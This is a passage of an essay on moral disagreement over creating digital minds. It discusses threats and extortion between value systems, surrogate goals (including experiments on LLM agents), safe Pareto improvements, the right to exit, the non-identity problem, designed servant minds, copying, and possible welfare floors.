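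Forethought imagines that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. She has no wish to hurt animals and makes the threat only because Bob would give up so much to prevent their suffering.

Alice's power over Bob depends on how bad he thinks her worst option is. Suppose a unit of resources is worth 1 to Bob when he spends it on his own aims. If the worst thing Alice could do with a unit were to waste it, he would give up nothing to stop her. If he scores a unit spent on cruelty at −100, he would give up to 100 of his own units to prevent it. A strict negative utilitarian is even easier to exploit, because he values his share only for keeping others from using it to cause harm. He would surrender all of it to prevent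 a single unit of cruelty, provided he trusted Alice to use the surrendered resources harmlessly. She could then repeat the threat to someone else, with more resources behind it.

### Threats, trades and sincere wishes

One way to tell a threat from a trade is to ask whether the target would be better off if the other party had never existed. Forethought describes a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. Collectors who sell to him prefer his money to their coins, and those who refuse keep their coins, so none of them would be better off without him. But Bob would probably be better off without Alice, because she wastes what he gives her if he pays, and the animals suffer if he refuses.

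This test also flags people who threaten nobody. If T's holders had never existed, space would be empty and S's score would be 0, but it is −0.056 even after S's holders secure safeguards on the best possible terms. T's holders differ from Alice in what they would do if nobody could compensate them.

| Other party | If they had never existed | If nobody could pay them | If payment is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
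| T's holders | Space is empty | They create a population without safeguards | They add safeguards for a price |
| Alice | Animals are safe | Animals are safe | Bob pays, or the animals suffer |

The possibility of payment helps S's holders, but it is the whole reason Bob is in danger.

Nobody can observe what Alice would have done without payments. She can claim that she enjoys cruelty, or that she needs the animals for research. Motives can also be mixed, as when a farmer who slightly prefers cheap cages pretends that he could not run his farm without them. A neighbour who built his sheds before he had heard of the animal advocate is probably sincere, while one who first mentions his plans in a letter asking her for money probably is not. But a patient extortionist can start building early, and a group that has only just become able to create digital minds has no past behaviour for others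 to judge. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which is mainly about future AI systems, Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from trades that benefit both sides.

### What carried-out threats could cost

If Bob gives in, Alice has no need to hurt the animals, and he loses only resources. Threats do the most damage when they fail. Alice may expect Bob to give in while he expects her to back down. She may then carry out the threat because she has committed to it or wants others to believe her future threats.

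Forethought argues that, on views that give bads heavy weight, even a few carried-out threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose a unit of resources scores 1 in its best use and −w when spent on carrying out a threat. If a fraction f of all resources goes to carried-out threats and the rest to the best use, the average score is (1 − f) − wf, which is zero when f = 1/(1 + w).

| Badness of a unit spent on threats (w) | Fraction that halves the future's value | Fraction that cancels it |
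|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The argument therefore depends heavily on w. Forethought gives three reasons why it might be large. A view may give bads more weight. It may count goods and bads separately, and limit how much goods can add but not how much bads can subtract. Or terrible things may take far fewer resources to make than good things of the same size, which would matter even to a classical utilitarian. If none of these holds, threats would have to consume a large part of all resources to do comparable damage. Forethought still expects a future close to the best on a view that has a low ceiling, counts goods and bads jointly, and weighs them about equally.

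The argument also depends on people carrying out threats on a meaningful scale, and Forethought does not estimate how likely that is. It says it has not looked deeply into the subject and that little public writing exists, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off and brings no direct gain, which is a reason to expect that few will be carried out. But Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible. These would help honest traders, but a threatener could also use one to convince the target that the threat was not a bluff.

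A further condition is that the threats harm something that really matters. If Alice threatened to desecrate a shrine and there was no god to be offended, carrying out the threat would waste some resources and upset the believers, but it would not be the catastrophe they feared.

Even if every victim gave in, so that nobody carried out a threat, Forethought thinks that people with the correct moral view could lose most of their resources, because they may be less willing than others to make threats. It concludes that threats are worth preventing even if doing so takes a lot of effort and resources.

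### Capping the payment

In his exchange with Lloyd, Michael St. Jules suggested limiting what a victim can be made to give up. Suppose A can choose between X, which B finds extremely harmful, and Y, which A likes nearly as much. St. Jules thought B should not have to give A much more than the difference between X and Y is worth to A. Under this limit, Alice would gain nothing from her threat, because she would rather not bother with mistreating animals. People who hold T do lose something by adding safeguards, so they could still demand compensation for that loss.

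But that is also the lowest price they would accept, so a strict cap would give S's holders all the gains from the trade. Sellers who cannot profit have little reason to negotiate or look for cheaper safeguards. St. Jules's "much more" lets them make some profit, but extortionists can too.

The cap works best for one uncertain person, such as J, who knows how each of her views ranks X and Y and so can't be deceived about it. Alice, by contrast, can lie to Bob about her ranking, and her cap would rise if she developed a real taste for cruelty. The cap also restricts Bob. Once Alice has bound herself to hurt the animals unless he gives her 50 units, he may prefer to give them to her even though the cap forbids it. The cap deters her only if she knows beforehand that he will obey it.

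### Refusing to pay

If Alice is certain that Bob will never pay, she has no reason to threaten him. Bob can more easily convince her of this if he has a strict rule against giving in to extortion. If he judges each act by its results, paying will often look better once she has made the threat, and she can predict that.

Refusal is also riskier the more Bob fears the threatened outcome. Suppose he would lose 10 by paying and considers the carried-out threat as bad as losing 1,000. If Alice will certainly threaten him once he is known to pay, refusing is better only if it reduces the chance that she carries out a threat to below 1%. If the threatened act were only as bad as losing 20, refusing would be better at any chance below 50%. These figures assume a single demand. Refusing is more attractive if Bob expects repeated demands.

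Baumann also warns that a policy of never giving in makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish people who adopt it, to discourage others. The punishment would target whatever the refuser cares about most. He thinks a firm commitment to refuse might still be valuable despite this risk.

Someone who refuses every demand also misses out on honest deals. If people who hold S mistook those who hold T for extortionists and refused their terms, they would never get the safeguards.

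### Outlawing threats

Most countries ban blackmail, and the ban works fairly well because the state is stronger than the blackmailer. Forethought doubts that groups with different moral views would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

A ban on threats would likely face several obstacles. A group that expected to profit from threats could demand compensation for giving them up, which would be a kind of extortion. Groups would also disagree about what to ban. S's holders might want the law to cover any plan to create a population without safeguards, and T's holders would see that as a ban on their way of life. If the law banned only insincere plans, a court would have to decide what T's holders would have done if nobody could pay them. Banning cruelty itself would avoid the question of motive but bind sincere people as well as extortionists.

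### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an otherwise pointless aim that someone adopts hoping others will threaten it instead of what he really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

In Baumann's example, a woman who fears being killed adopts a surrogate goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this enough, a criminal can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening her life. The surrogate goal does not stop extortion, since she may still pay him. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the only result is a platinum sphere. Bob could do the same by coming to dread the sphere as much as he dreads cruelty to animals.

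Baumann wants the change to leave threateners no better or worse off. If threatening the sphere is too easy, for instance because death threats are illegal and threats against the sphere are not, the victim will face more threats. If it is too hard, the criminal will go back to threatening her life.

This balance is difficult to strike when the threatener knows something the victim does not. Suppose Bob thinks Alice would lose 10 by carrying out a threat against either the animals or his surrogate goal. Alice knows that her neighbours don't mind cruelty, so she would lose only 8 by hurting the animals, and she will threaten them instead of the surrogate. Bob could choose a surrogate that she would lose only 7 by attacking, but that would make him easier to threaten. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a trade-off between deflecting threats and keeping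 a good bargaining position. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models it mathematically.

Alice must also believe that Bob cares about the sphere. People usually learn what others value by watching what they do, but Bob does not want to waste money campaigning against platinum spheres all his life. Baumann suggests that Bob could care about spheres only when someone makes one to carry out a threat. But Bob would then have to recognise threats, which was the original difficulty.

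If the woman's relatives also want her to live, the criminal may still prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her. Baumann thinks the family would need surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their real ones.

The greatest obstacle to using surrogate goals for human moral views is that people can't just decide to dread a sphere. Baumann accepts this and thinks the method is more realistic for AI systems, though he imagines that a whole society might teach the next generation a new goal. He also suggests that one could see strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books as surrogate goals for the success of a country or religion, but he calls this debatable. That interpretation would not reassure a believer who thinks the book itself is sacred, because for him burning it is a real loss.

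### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person whom a language model is advising or representing. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

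The researchers compared four methods. The first explained surrogate goals in the instructions, and the second used fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. In the other two, the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then answered the translation without seeing the original. These two differed only in whether the researchers also trained the model to translate.

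Fine-tuning was best at making the models respond alike to the two kinds of threat, and the step-by-step method came close. Written instructions alone did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested the models on 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In these, the step-by-step method changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5% and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%, so they favour the step-by-step method overall.

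The experiments tested only the target of the threat, so they did not show that a threatener would choose to burn money instead of spreading rumours. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were about two years old when the paper appeared. Each scenario offered only two responses, giving in or not. Oesterheld and colleagues note that real victims have other options, such as running advertisements to counter the rumours, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

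### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to a bargaining situation that leave every party at least as well off, however they would have behaved without the change. The parties can therefore accept such a change without agreeing about who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or swerve. Before playing, the drivers agree to write down their choices and let a binding rule turn those choices into real actions. The first number in each pair is the first driver's score.

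| Choices | Original game | Agreed game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every score moves halfway towards 5. The choices compare as before, so a driver who would have dared in the original game should still dare. Neither driver does worse than in the original, whatever they choose.

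The extra value comes from the second driver conceding completely, which they would never do alone. This scores 8 for the first driver and 0 for the second. The total of 8 is higher than any other, so the drivers can use this option and share the gain. When only the first dares, the second concedes and receives 3 in return. When both dare, the rule makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, which averages −2 each.

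Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a way to avoid the crash. The drivers sell an outsider a claim that pays out if both write "dare". They then always take one of the best available outcomes, and if both have written "dare", they pay the outsider as much as they would have lost in the crash. In tests on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes, allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because a payment can shift gains from one player to the other.

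These results assume that players can transfer value to each other without loss or limit. Drivers who both want money can come close to that, but people who hold T and S cannot, because a gain on one view has no fixed equivalent on the other. Someone must also enforce the agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that players can check by observing what happens, which would work better for neighbours than for groups in distant galaxies.

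It is also uncertain whether anyone will adopt such an agreement in time. DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems or their overseers might first lock in commitments that rule it out. For example, if two groups each bind themselves to take 60% of the same galaxies before learning of the other's commitment, neither can back down afterward.

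## Creating new beings as the limit of toleration

Most people who think that monks waste their lives still leave monasteries alone, because monks choose to enter and can walk out. The case for separate territories relies on the same reasoning. If a group lives by rules that its neighbours find degrading, the neighbours can tell themselves that its members accept the rules or would go elsewhere. They cannot tell themselves this about new minds that the group creates. A mind cannot consent to its creation or refuse the life on offer before it exists. Once it exists, its makers may control whether it can leave, and may already have determined whether it will want to.

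### The right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick based his account of the good society on the right to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he supposes that you can create a world and its people by imagining them. Those people have the same power, so they can stay or leave for a world of their own. A world is stable if nobody in it can think of another lasting world they would rather live in. A world where you were an absolute monarch exploiting everyone else would not be stable, because your subjects would do better in the same world without you and would all move there.

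Nozick saw that you could imagine subjects who want nothing more than to live in your world, "even though in it they are abject slaves", and who would never leave. He therefore forbids you to describe people in a way that guarantees that they will most want to live in your world or to obey a particular person. You also may not give them a past that you know will cause such wants. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that without a rule like this, anyone could make a world stable by specifying what its inhabitants want.

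Nozick's real-life counterpart to these worlds is a "framework" of many communities that people can join, shape and leave, with a minimal state to stop the communities from invading each other. A community may ban books, regulate sex or make its members share all their property, since nobody has to join it. Nozick even thinks a free society would let someone sell himself into slavery, although nobody may make that choice for anyone else.

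Nozick lists several differences between the thought experiment and real life. One is that "we cannot create all the people whose existence we desire". People who could make digital minds to order would come much closer to doing so, and they could make the abject slaves that a rule kept out of the thought experiment. The framework has no clear counterpart to that rule. In a footnote on genetic engineering, he even likes the idea of a "genetic supermarket", where parents choose their children's traits "within certain moral limits", but he doesn't say what the limits are.

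The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies on exit even more heavily. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a liberal society to a sea and the associations within it to islands. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that each association sets its own rules and enforces them on its members, and those who won't comply leave or face exclusion. Kukathas values this arrangement because it lets people live by their consciences, even if they have no interest in freedom. He would not make any group teach its members to question their beliefs.

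A woman who has grown up in a closed religious group might find the outside world baffling, and critics doubt that she is free to leave. According to the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, Kukathas accepts that exit "can be extremely costly", but he thinks a person can still be free to leave. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting conscience but argue that a right to leave does not protect it well enough. Bader's reading of Nozick suggests why. Staying is good evidence that members think their community is the best one only if they would lose nothing by leaving and nobody is forcing them to stay.

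A digital mind could fail this test more badly than any human. If it runs on its makers' computers, it can leave only if someone else agrees to run it, and it may never have learned that anyone would. Nozick worries about a member who wants to leave after his community has paid for his education on the understanding that he would use his skills at home. The makers of a digital mind could go further and claim that it owes them the cost of its entire existence.

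In *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, Kukathas (2001) imagines a Federation of Liberty whose basic rule is that nobody may start using violence against other people or their property. He has acknowledged that such a federation could end up with no communities that value liberty, and that even slavery might be lawful in it.

### Children of strict communities

Human children are the nearest existing case, since they also enter a community without choosing it. Nozick admits that they pose a problem, which he leaves unresolved. He thinks somebody must make sure they learn what other ways of life exist, but he recognizes that a strict community might consider it vital that its young never hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

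*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three Amish fathers who refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to high school, although state law required attendance until 16. A county court fined each father $5. The Amish live apart from modern society, mostly as farmers, and the fathers believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with them. Wisconsin had argued that some of the children would later leave the Amish and be unprepared for life outside. The Court called this highly speculative, because the children already had eight years of schooling and were learning practical skills at home.

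The Court also treated the case as a dispute between the state and the parents. Nobody had claimed that the children wanted to go to high school, and only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified. Justice William Douglas objected that the children's future was at stake, so the courts should have asked the other two as well. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut and would have to break with Amish tradition to do so. Justice Byron White voted with the majority but found the question close. He said the case would be very different if the parents had refused all schooling.

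Feinberg developed Douglas's concern into a general principle in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, explains that the principle rests on "rights in trust", which children cannot exercise until they are adults. A child cannot choose a career or a religion, for instance, but her parents can rule out the choice before she is old enough to make it.

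In *No right to an open future*, Millum finds no compelling argument for a separate right to an open future, and thinks that the child's interests and other rights can support whatever is sound in the idea. It is also hard to compare how many options children have. An Amish upbringing rules out becoming an astronaut, but a child raised in the city has little chance of becoming a fully accepted member of an Amish church. Someone who says that the city child has the more open future is already relying on a view about which options matter.

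### Treatment refused for a child

Even in *Yoder*, the Court said that the state may limit parents' power if their decisions "jeopardize the health or safety of the child". The English High Court faced such a case in 1990, in *Re E*. Doctors wanted to give blood transfusions to a 15-year-old boy with leukaemia. He and his parents refused because they were Jehovah's Witnesses, who believe that God forbids transfusions. The judge, Alan Ward, accepted that the boy was intelligent and sincere, but thought he did not fully understand what dying of the disease would be like. He authorised the transfusions.

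When the boy turned 18, he had the right to refuse them himself. He did so, and he died. The court had kept his future open for about two years, and he then chose what his parents had wanted for him. People who think he was mistaken can still see why the doctors let him refuse at 18, when the decision was his, but not at 15.

Outsiders can protect a human child in this way because childhood ends. But makers could build a digital mind that was an adult from its first moment, with its convictions already in place. It would have no childhood during which a court could step in to keep its choices open, and no later age at which its consent would start to count.

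Feinberg's principle also depends on the child having natural tendencies of her own. He thought that good parents follow these tendencies, which exist before anyone has raised her. An Amish girl may have a gift for the piano that her parents did not choose and would rather she lacked. A fully designed mind has no tendencies except those its makers chose or failed to prevent. The usual legal standard has the same weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to have others consider their "best interests". The makers of a mind could comply by giving it interests that their plans already served.

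Opponents of cloning and genetic engineering already appeal to a child's right to an open future. But philosophers disagree about how these techniques threaten it, as *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* notes.

### A mind that would not otherwise exist

The makers of a mind can defend their design by pointing out that, under a sufficiently different one, that mind would never have existed. It therefore cannot complain that the other design would have been better for it. The Amish parents did not have this defence, because Frieda Yoder would have existed whether or not she went to high school, so she could ask which would have been better for her.

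Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a girl of 14 who decides to have a child now and, because she is so young, gives it a bad start in life. By waiting several years, she could have given a child a better start, but it would have been a different child. As long as her actual child's life is worth living, her decision does not seem to have made anyone worse off. Most people still think she should have waited.

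Gregory Kavka (1982) gave an example closer to the case of digital minds. In a country where slavery is legal, a slaveholder offers a couple $50,000 to have a child and hand it over to him. They had not planned to have children, but they want a yacht, so they agree. The child's life as a slave is hard but better than no life. The couple can say that the child would not have existed without the contract.

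One reply is that some lives are so bad that creating them wrongs the person who lives them. *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* quotes Feinberg's view that nobody should bring a child into the world unless "certain very minimal conditions of wellbeing are assured". Feinberg suggested that parents fail this test if they doom all the child's future interests to defeat. The test rules out creating a mind that will only suffer, but it might permit creating Kavka's slave.

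The couple's defence may explain why the child exists, but it does not show that the slaveholder must keep it as a slave. Once the child is born, he could free it, and it would be the same child with a better life. Makers who say they would never have built a mind they could not use are in his position. At most, the non-identity problem excuses the features they could not have changed without making a different mind, but not how they treat the mind afterwards.

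Parfit answered that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. He argued that if the same number of people will live whichever choice we make, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. By this principle the girl should wait, and the makers should choose the design that would have the better life. But someone who criticises her neighbours on this ground is no longer objecting on behalf of a victim. She is closer to the believer who condemns contented digital minds, and can complain of at most a "free-floating" evil.

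The principle also does not apply when the options would create different numbers of beings. Suppose the resources needed for one free and well-educated mind would support a thousand contented servants. Makers who choose the servants can say they created more happiness. Parfit looked for a principle that would cover such cases but found none that satisfied him.

### Minds designed to want their lives

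The contented servant is the hard case because it has no complaint of its own. Its makers design it to love the work they need done. It would turn down an offer to leave, and it would be upset if a well-meaning neighbour set it free.

The usual objection is that this endorsement is no evidence that the mind is faring well, because its makers would have got it either way. Suppose, for comparison, you think there is a 50% chance that Amish life suits a particular young woman. If nine in ten of those it suits remain Amish, and only three in ten of the others do, learning that she has stayed should raise your confidence to 75%. Her staying is evidence because people the life doesn't suit are more likely to leave. Some do leave, and Justice Douglas cited estimates that 30% left one Pennsylvania church and up to half left elsewhere. If a mind will stay whether or not its life suits it, its staying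 should leave your confidence at 50%.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends the makers in "Designing People to Serve" (2012). Humans did not choose their basic wants either. Evolution made people want food, sex and the company of their children, and parents and schools instilled other wants. Nobody thinks a mother's love for her baby is worthless because natural selection produced it. If a robot loves doing laundry because an engineer made it so, Petersen sees no good reason to treat its satisfaction as less real.

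Evolution isn't an agent with plans for the mother or a stake in her work, while the engineer wants his laundry done. But a want's origin doesn't settle its value, since parents also teach their children kindness partly because kind children are easier to live with. A more useful difference is that parents can't determine what their children will want. Children often turn against their parents, and a practice that makes people miserable tends to produce rebels. A skilled designer could create beings who are just as miserable but never rebel.

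The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reach a less permissive conclusion in "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020). They imagine a space probe with a mind like a human's, designed to fly into the Sun for science and to be delighted to die that way. They think makers of such a mind should give it an appropriate sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore values other than the ones they gave it. If the probe could seriously consider refusing and still wanted to go, its makers could learn something from its choice. But it might refuse, so makers who need a probe have a reason not to give it that freedom.

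Whether the servant is badly off also depends on what makes a life go well. If only feelings matter, its engineered wants don't matter in themselves, and a neighbour should ask whether it enjoys doing the laundry. If a good life consists in getting what you want, the servant has one, whoever chose the wants. If a good life requires independence or self-respect, the servant lacks something, though it will never miss it. Groups that hold different theories can therefore disagree about whether the same contented minds are a triumph or an atrocity, and asking the minds will not settle the matter.

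### Copies

A human community that mistreats its children can raise only so many of them. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explain in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) why this limit would not hold for digital minds. Someone with enough computers could copy an adult mind in far less time than it takes to raise a child. The copies might also run much faster than humans and need far fewer resources.

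A group with a small share of resources could therefore include most of the world's moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. If a share s of all resources goes to digital minds, humans use the rest, and c digital minds can live on what one human uses, then digital minds make up sc/(sc + 1 − s) of the total. The table gives this fraction for some possible values.

| Share used for digital minds | 100 live on one human's resources | 10,000 do | 1 million do |
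|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% of all minds | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% | 99% |

The damage can still grow in proportion to the share of resources, since twice the share supports twice as many minds. But each unit of resources can do far more harm than the objectors gain from a unit of their own. Suppose the resources that support one human can support 10,000 digital minds, and the objectors consider each of those lives as bad as a human life is good. By their standards, a unit of resources then does 10,000 times as much harm when it supports digital minds as it does good when it supports humans. The objectors would need more than 99.99% of all resources for the total to be positive.

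Copying also undermines consent. Suppose a company makes 1,000 different minds and offers each the chance to leave, and 999 do. It then makes a billion copies of the one that stayed. If a visitor asked the copies, almost all would say they were satisfied with a life that nearly all the original minds had rejected. In "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent may not protect digital minds if someone has engineered that consent, or if an unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge exploited underclass.

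Nozick's rule that people may sell themselves into slavery runs into trouble when minds can be copied. Suppose a digital mind sells itself into slavery and its buyer copies it a million times. Every copy remembers signing. If the copies are new people, nobody had the right to sign for them, and they are free. If they are all the same person, one signature has enslaved a million minds. Nozick supposed that if a whole generation signed away its freedom, the framework would start again when its children came of age. But copies have no childhood and would begin with the contract already in force.

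Bostrom and Shulman also point out that if every mind had a vote, a group could win elections by making many copies of minds that agreed with it. It could increase its share of resources in the same way if each moral view received a share in proportion to the number of people who held it.

### Three species and their young

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), a human spaceship meets two alien species at the same star, and each group objects to how the others' children live. The Babyeaters, as the humans call them, have many children and eat most of them alive, although the children can think and are terrified. The custom began as a way to limit their population and has become the centre of their morality, and they sincerely urge the humans to adopt it. The Superhappies, who have removed pain from their own lives, are horrified by the Babyeaters and also by the humans,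 who let their children grow up with pain.

| Species | What it does | Who objects |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat most of their children | Humans and Superhappies, for the children's sake |
| Humans | Let their children feel pain | Superhappies, for the children's sake, and Babyeaters, because humans don't eat them |
| Superhappies | Have removed pain from themselves | Babyeaters, because Superhappies eat no children, and humans, if the Superhappies try to change them too |

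Suppose each species took a third of the stars and promised to stay there. Most humans would then accept how the Superhappies live, because adults may choose to feel no pain. The agreement would not help the young Babyeaters. Their parents defend eating them, but most of those with the strongest reason to object die before they can join the debate. The Superhappies would have the same objection to human childhood, because children did not choose to feel pain either. The Babyeaters would think both other species were raising their young to be wicked.

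The Superhappies, who are by far the most powerful, propose to change everyone's wants instead. The Babyeaters would eat their children before they became conscious. Humans would no longer feel pain or embarrassment, and both humans and Superhappies would come to want to eat babies that had never been conscious. In one of the story's two endings, humanity accepts. In the other, members of the crew blow up a star, killing billions of people, to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity. They know that the altered humans would have been happy and glad of the change, but they don't accept this as a reason to allow it.

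## Minimum welfare for every created mind

A welfare floor sets the minimum quality of life that anyone may give a mind they create. It applies to every share of resources, and above that minimum the holders of each view may use their share as they like. For example, if the three species in Yudkowsky's story had divided the stars and agreed that nobody may eat a child who can think, the young Babyeaters would have lived, and their parents could have kept all their other customs.

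### Four possible floors

The table gives four rules that could serve as a floor, alone or together.

| Floor | What it forbids | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering limit | Any extreme suffering | How bad the worst moments are, and how long they last for the mind itself |
| Worthwhile life | A life that is bad on the whole | All the good and bad in the life, and the point where they balance |
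| Exit | Holding a mind that wants to end its life or go elsewhere | Whether it understands the choice and has anywhere to go |
| Guarantor | Creating a mind without money set aside for its upkeep | The cost of the upkeep and the guarantor's wealth |

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) very tentatively proposes that digital minds should spend nearly all their time above a "zero point", where good and bad balance, and no time far below it. The first condition guards against creating a mind that is slightly miserable for a century, which never comes near the suffering limit but has a bad life on the whole. The second guards against creating a mind that spends an hour in agony and then a century in happiness, because its maker has broken the suffering limit even though its life is worthwhile.

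A welfare minimum has to count time as the mind experiences it. If a mind runs a thousand times faster than a human one, a fault that lasts an hour could mean about six weeks of agony. The zero point, where welfare is neither good nor bad, is harder to settle. Bostrom and Shulman think it is easier to show that an AI system has goals than to show that it feels good or bad.

A rule requiring worthwhile lives also sets no minimum lifespan. A company could run each mind for ten pleasant minutes, delete it and start another. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that economic pressure could lead owners to keep replacing old minds with more productive ones. If an early death is bad for a mind, the rule needs a minimum lifespan too.

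An exit rule lets a mind decide for itself whether its life is good enough to continue, so outsiders don't have to judge. But a mind as simple as a chicken's could not use the rule, and makers could design a more intelligent mind never to want to exit. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that a mind's approval of its own existence does not excuse creating it if its life will probably be wretched. A maker could also evade the rule by letting a mind end its life and then restarting it from a backup.

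The guarantor rule comes from a thought experiment. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that societies would then limit reproduction, for example by making parents deposit enough money to meet the child's needs or by rationing permits. Digital minds might need this protection because owners could keep copying them until each earned barely enough to cover its running costs.

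Suppose a mind costs $10 a year to run, and the law requires a deposit of a century's upkeep in advance. One mind then needs $1,000, and a billion copies need $1 trillion. This minimum is the easiest to check, because inspectors only have to count money. It prevents neglect but not cruelty, since the slaveholder in Kavka's example could easily have paid the deposit.

### What a floor does for T and S

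Suppose a floor requires T's holders to add the safeguards that remove nine-tenths of what S's holders object to. The table compares the result with the outcomes when there is no floor and each side starts with half of the resources.

| Arrangement | Score on T | Score on S |
|---|---|---|
| No floor and no deal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Floor | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| No floor, and S's holders buy safeguards at the lowest price | 0.5 | −0.056 |
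| No floor, and the two sides reach the Nash solution | 0.9 | −0.1 |

With the floor, T's holders lose a tenth of their value, S's loss falls by 90%, and S's holders give up nothing. But T's holders can also no longer offer safeguards in a trade. Without a floor, S's holders would give up their whole half of space to get safeguards everywhere. With one, they already have the safeguards, so they keep their half and leave it empty. T's holders end up with 0.45 instead of 0.9.

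T's holders therefore have good reason to resist a floor if they expect to bargain. S's holders can answer that nobody ever had a right to make minds suffer, so T's holders had nothing to trade. Whether half of space stays empty depends on which side is right.

A floor does not improve the outcome on a view that counts any extreme suffering as a catastrophe. In the earlier example of 10²⁰ lives, one in a million contained extreme suffering throughout. Removing nine-tenths of these lives of extreme suffering would still leave 10¹³, so T's holders would give up part of their value without improving the outcome on the strict view. But someone who holds a threshold view and also wants to minimize the expected number of tortured lives would gain a great deal.

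A guaranteed minimum level of welfare does nothing for believers who think that creating minds is sacrilege, because they object to contented minds too. It could even leave them worse off, because allies who worry only about suffering might then stop opposing the creation of minds.

### A constraint or a heavy price

If the minimum is a side constraint, a maker may not let a mind fall below it, whatever the maker could gain. A law could instead impose a large fine for each mind that falls below the minimum. Nozick, who introduced the term "side constraint", stressed that a constraint limits what each person may do and does not set a goal of minimizing violations. Suppose a laboratory could learn how to spare a thousand minds from agony by putting one mind through it. The constraint would forbid the experiment. The fine would allow it if the laboratory paid, so someone who only wanted less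 suffering would prefer the fine.

The two also differ when makers cannot rule out that a mind will fall below the welfare floor. Hardware fails and programs have bugs, so any new mind might have a small chance of doing so. If the constraint forbids even the smallest chance, it forbids creating any mind. The same rule would forbid humans from having children, since no parent can guarantee that a child will never suffer terribly.

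If the floor is enforced by a price, makers take precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves in fines. Suppose T's holders plan to create a trillion minds. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of falling below the floor, and every tenfold cut in that chance costs another 1% of what the mind is worth to them. In the table, a fine of 1,000 equals the worth of a thousand minds to them.

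| Rule | Chance of a breach that T's holders choose | Expected breaches | Value lost to precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 million | None |
| Fine of 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 2% |
| Fine of 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 10 | 5% |
| No chance of a breach allowed | They create no minds | 0 | Everything |

With the lowest fine, they take no precautions, because the expected fine is only 0.1% of a mind's worth and the first precaution uses up 1%. With the highest fine, they almost eliminate breaches and keep 95% of the value. S's holders would be happy with that result, but setting the fine means choosing an exchange rate between good lives and terrible ones, which is what the views disagree about.

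People may also treat a fine as permission. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at day-care centres in Haifa. When some centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they went on doing so after the fines ended. A rich group might likewise treat a fine for torture as a fee and budget for it.

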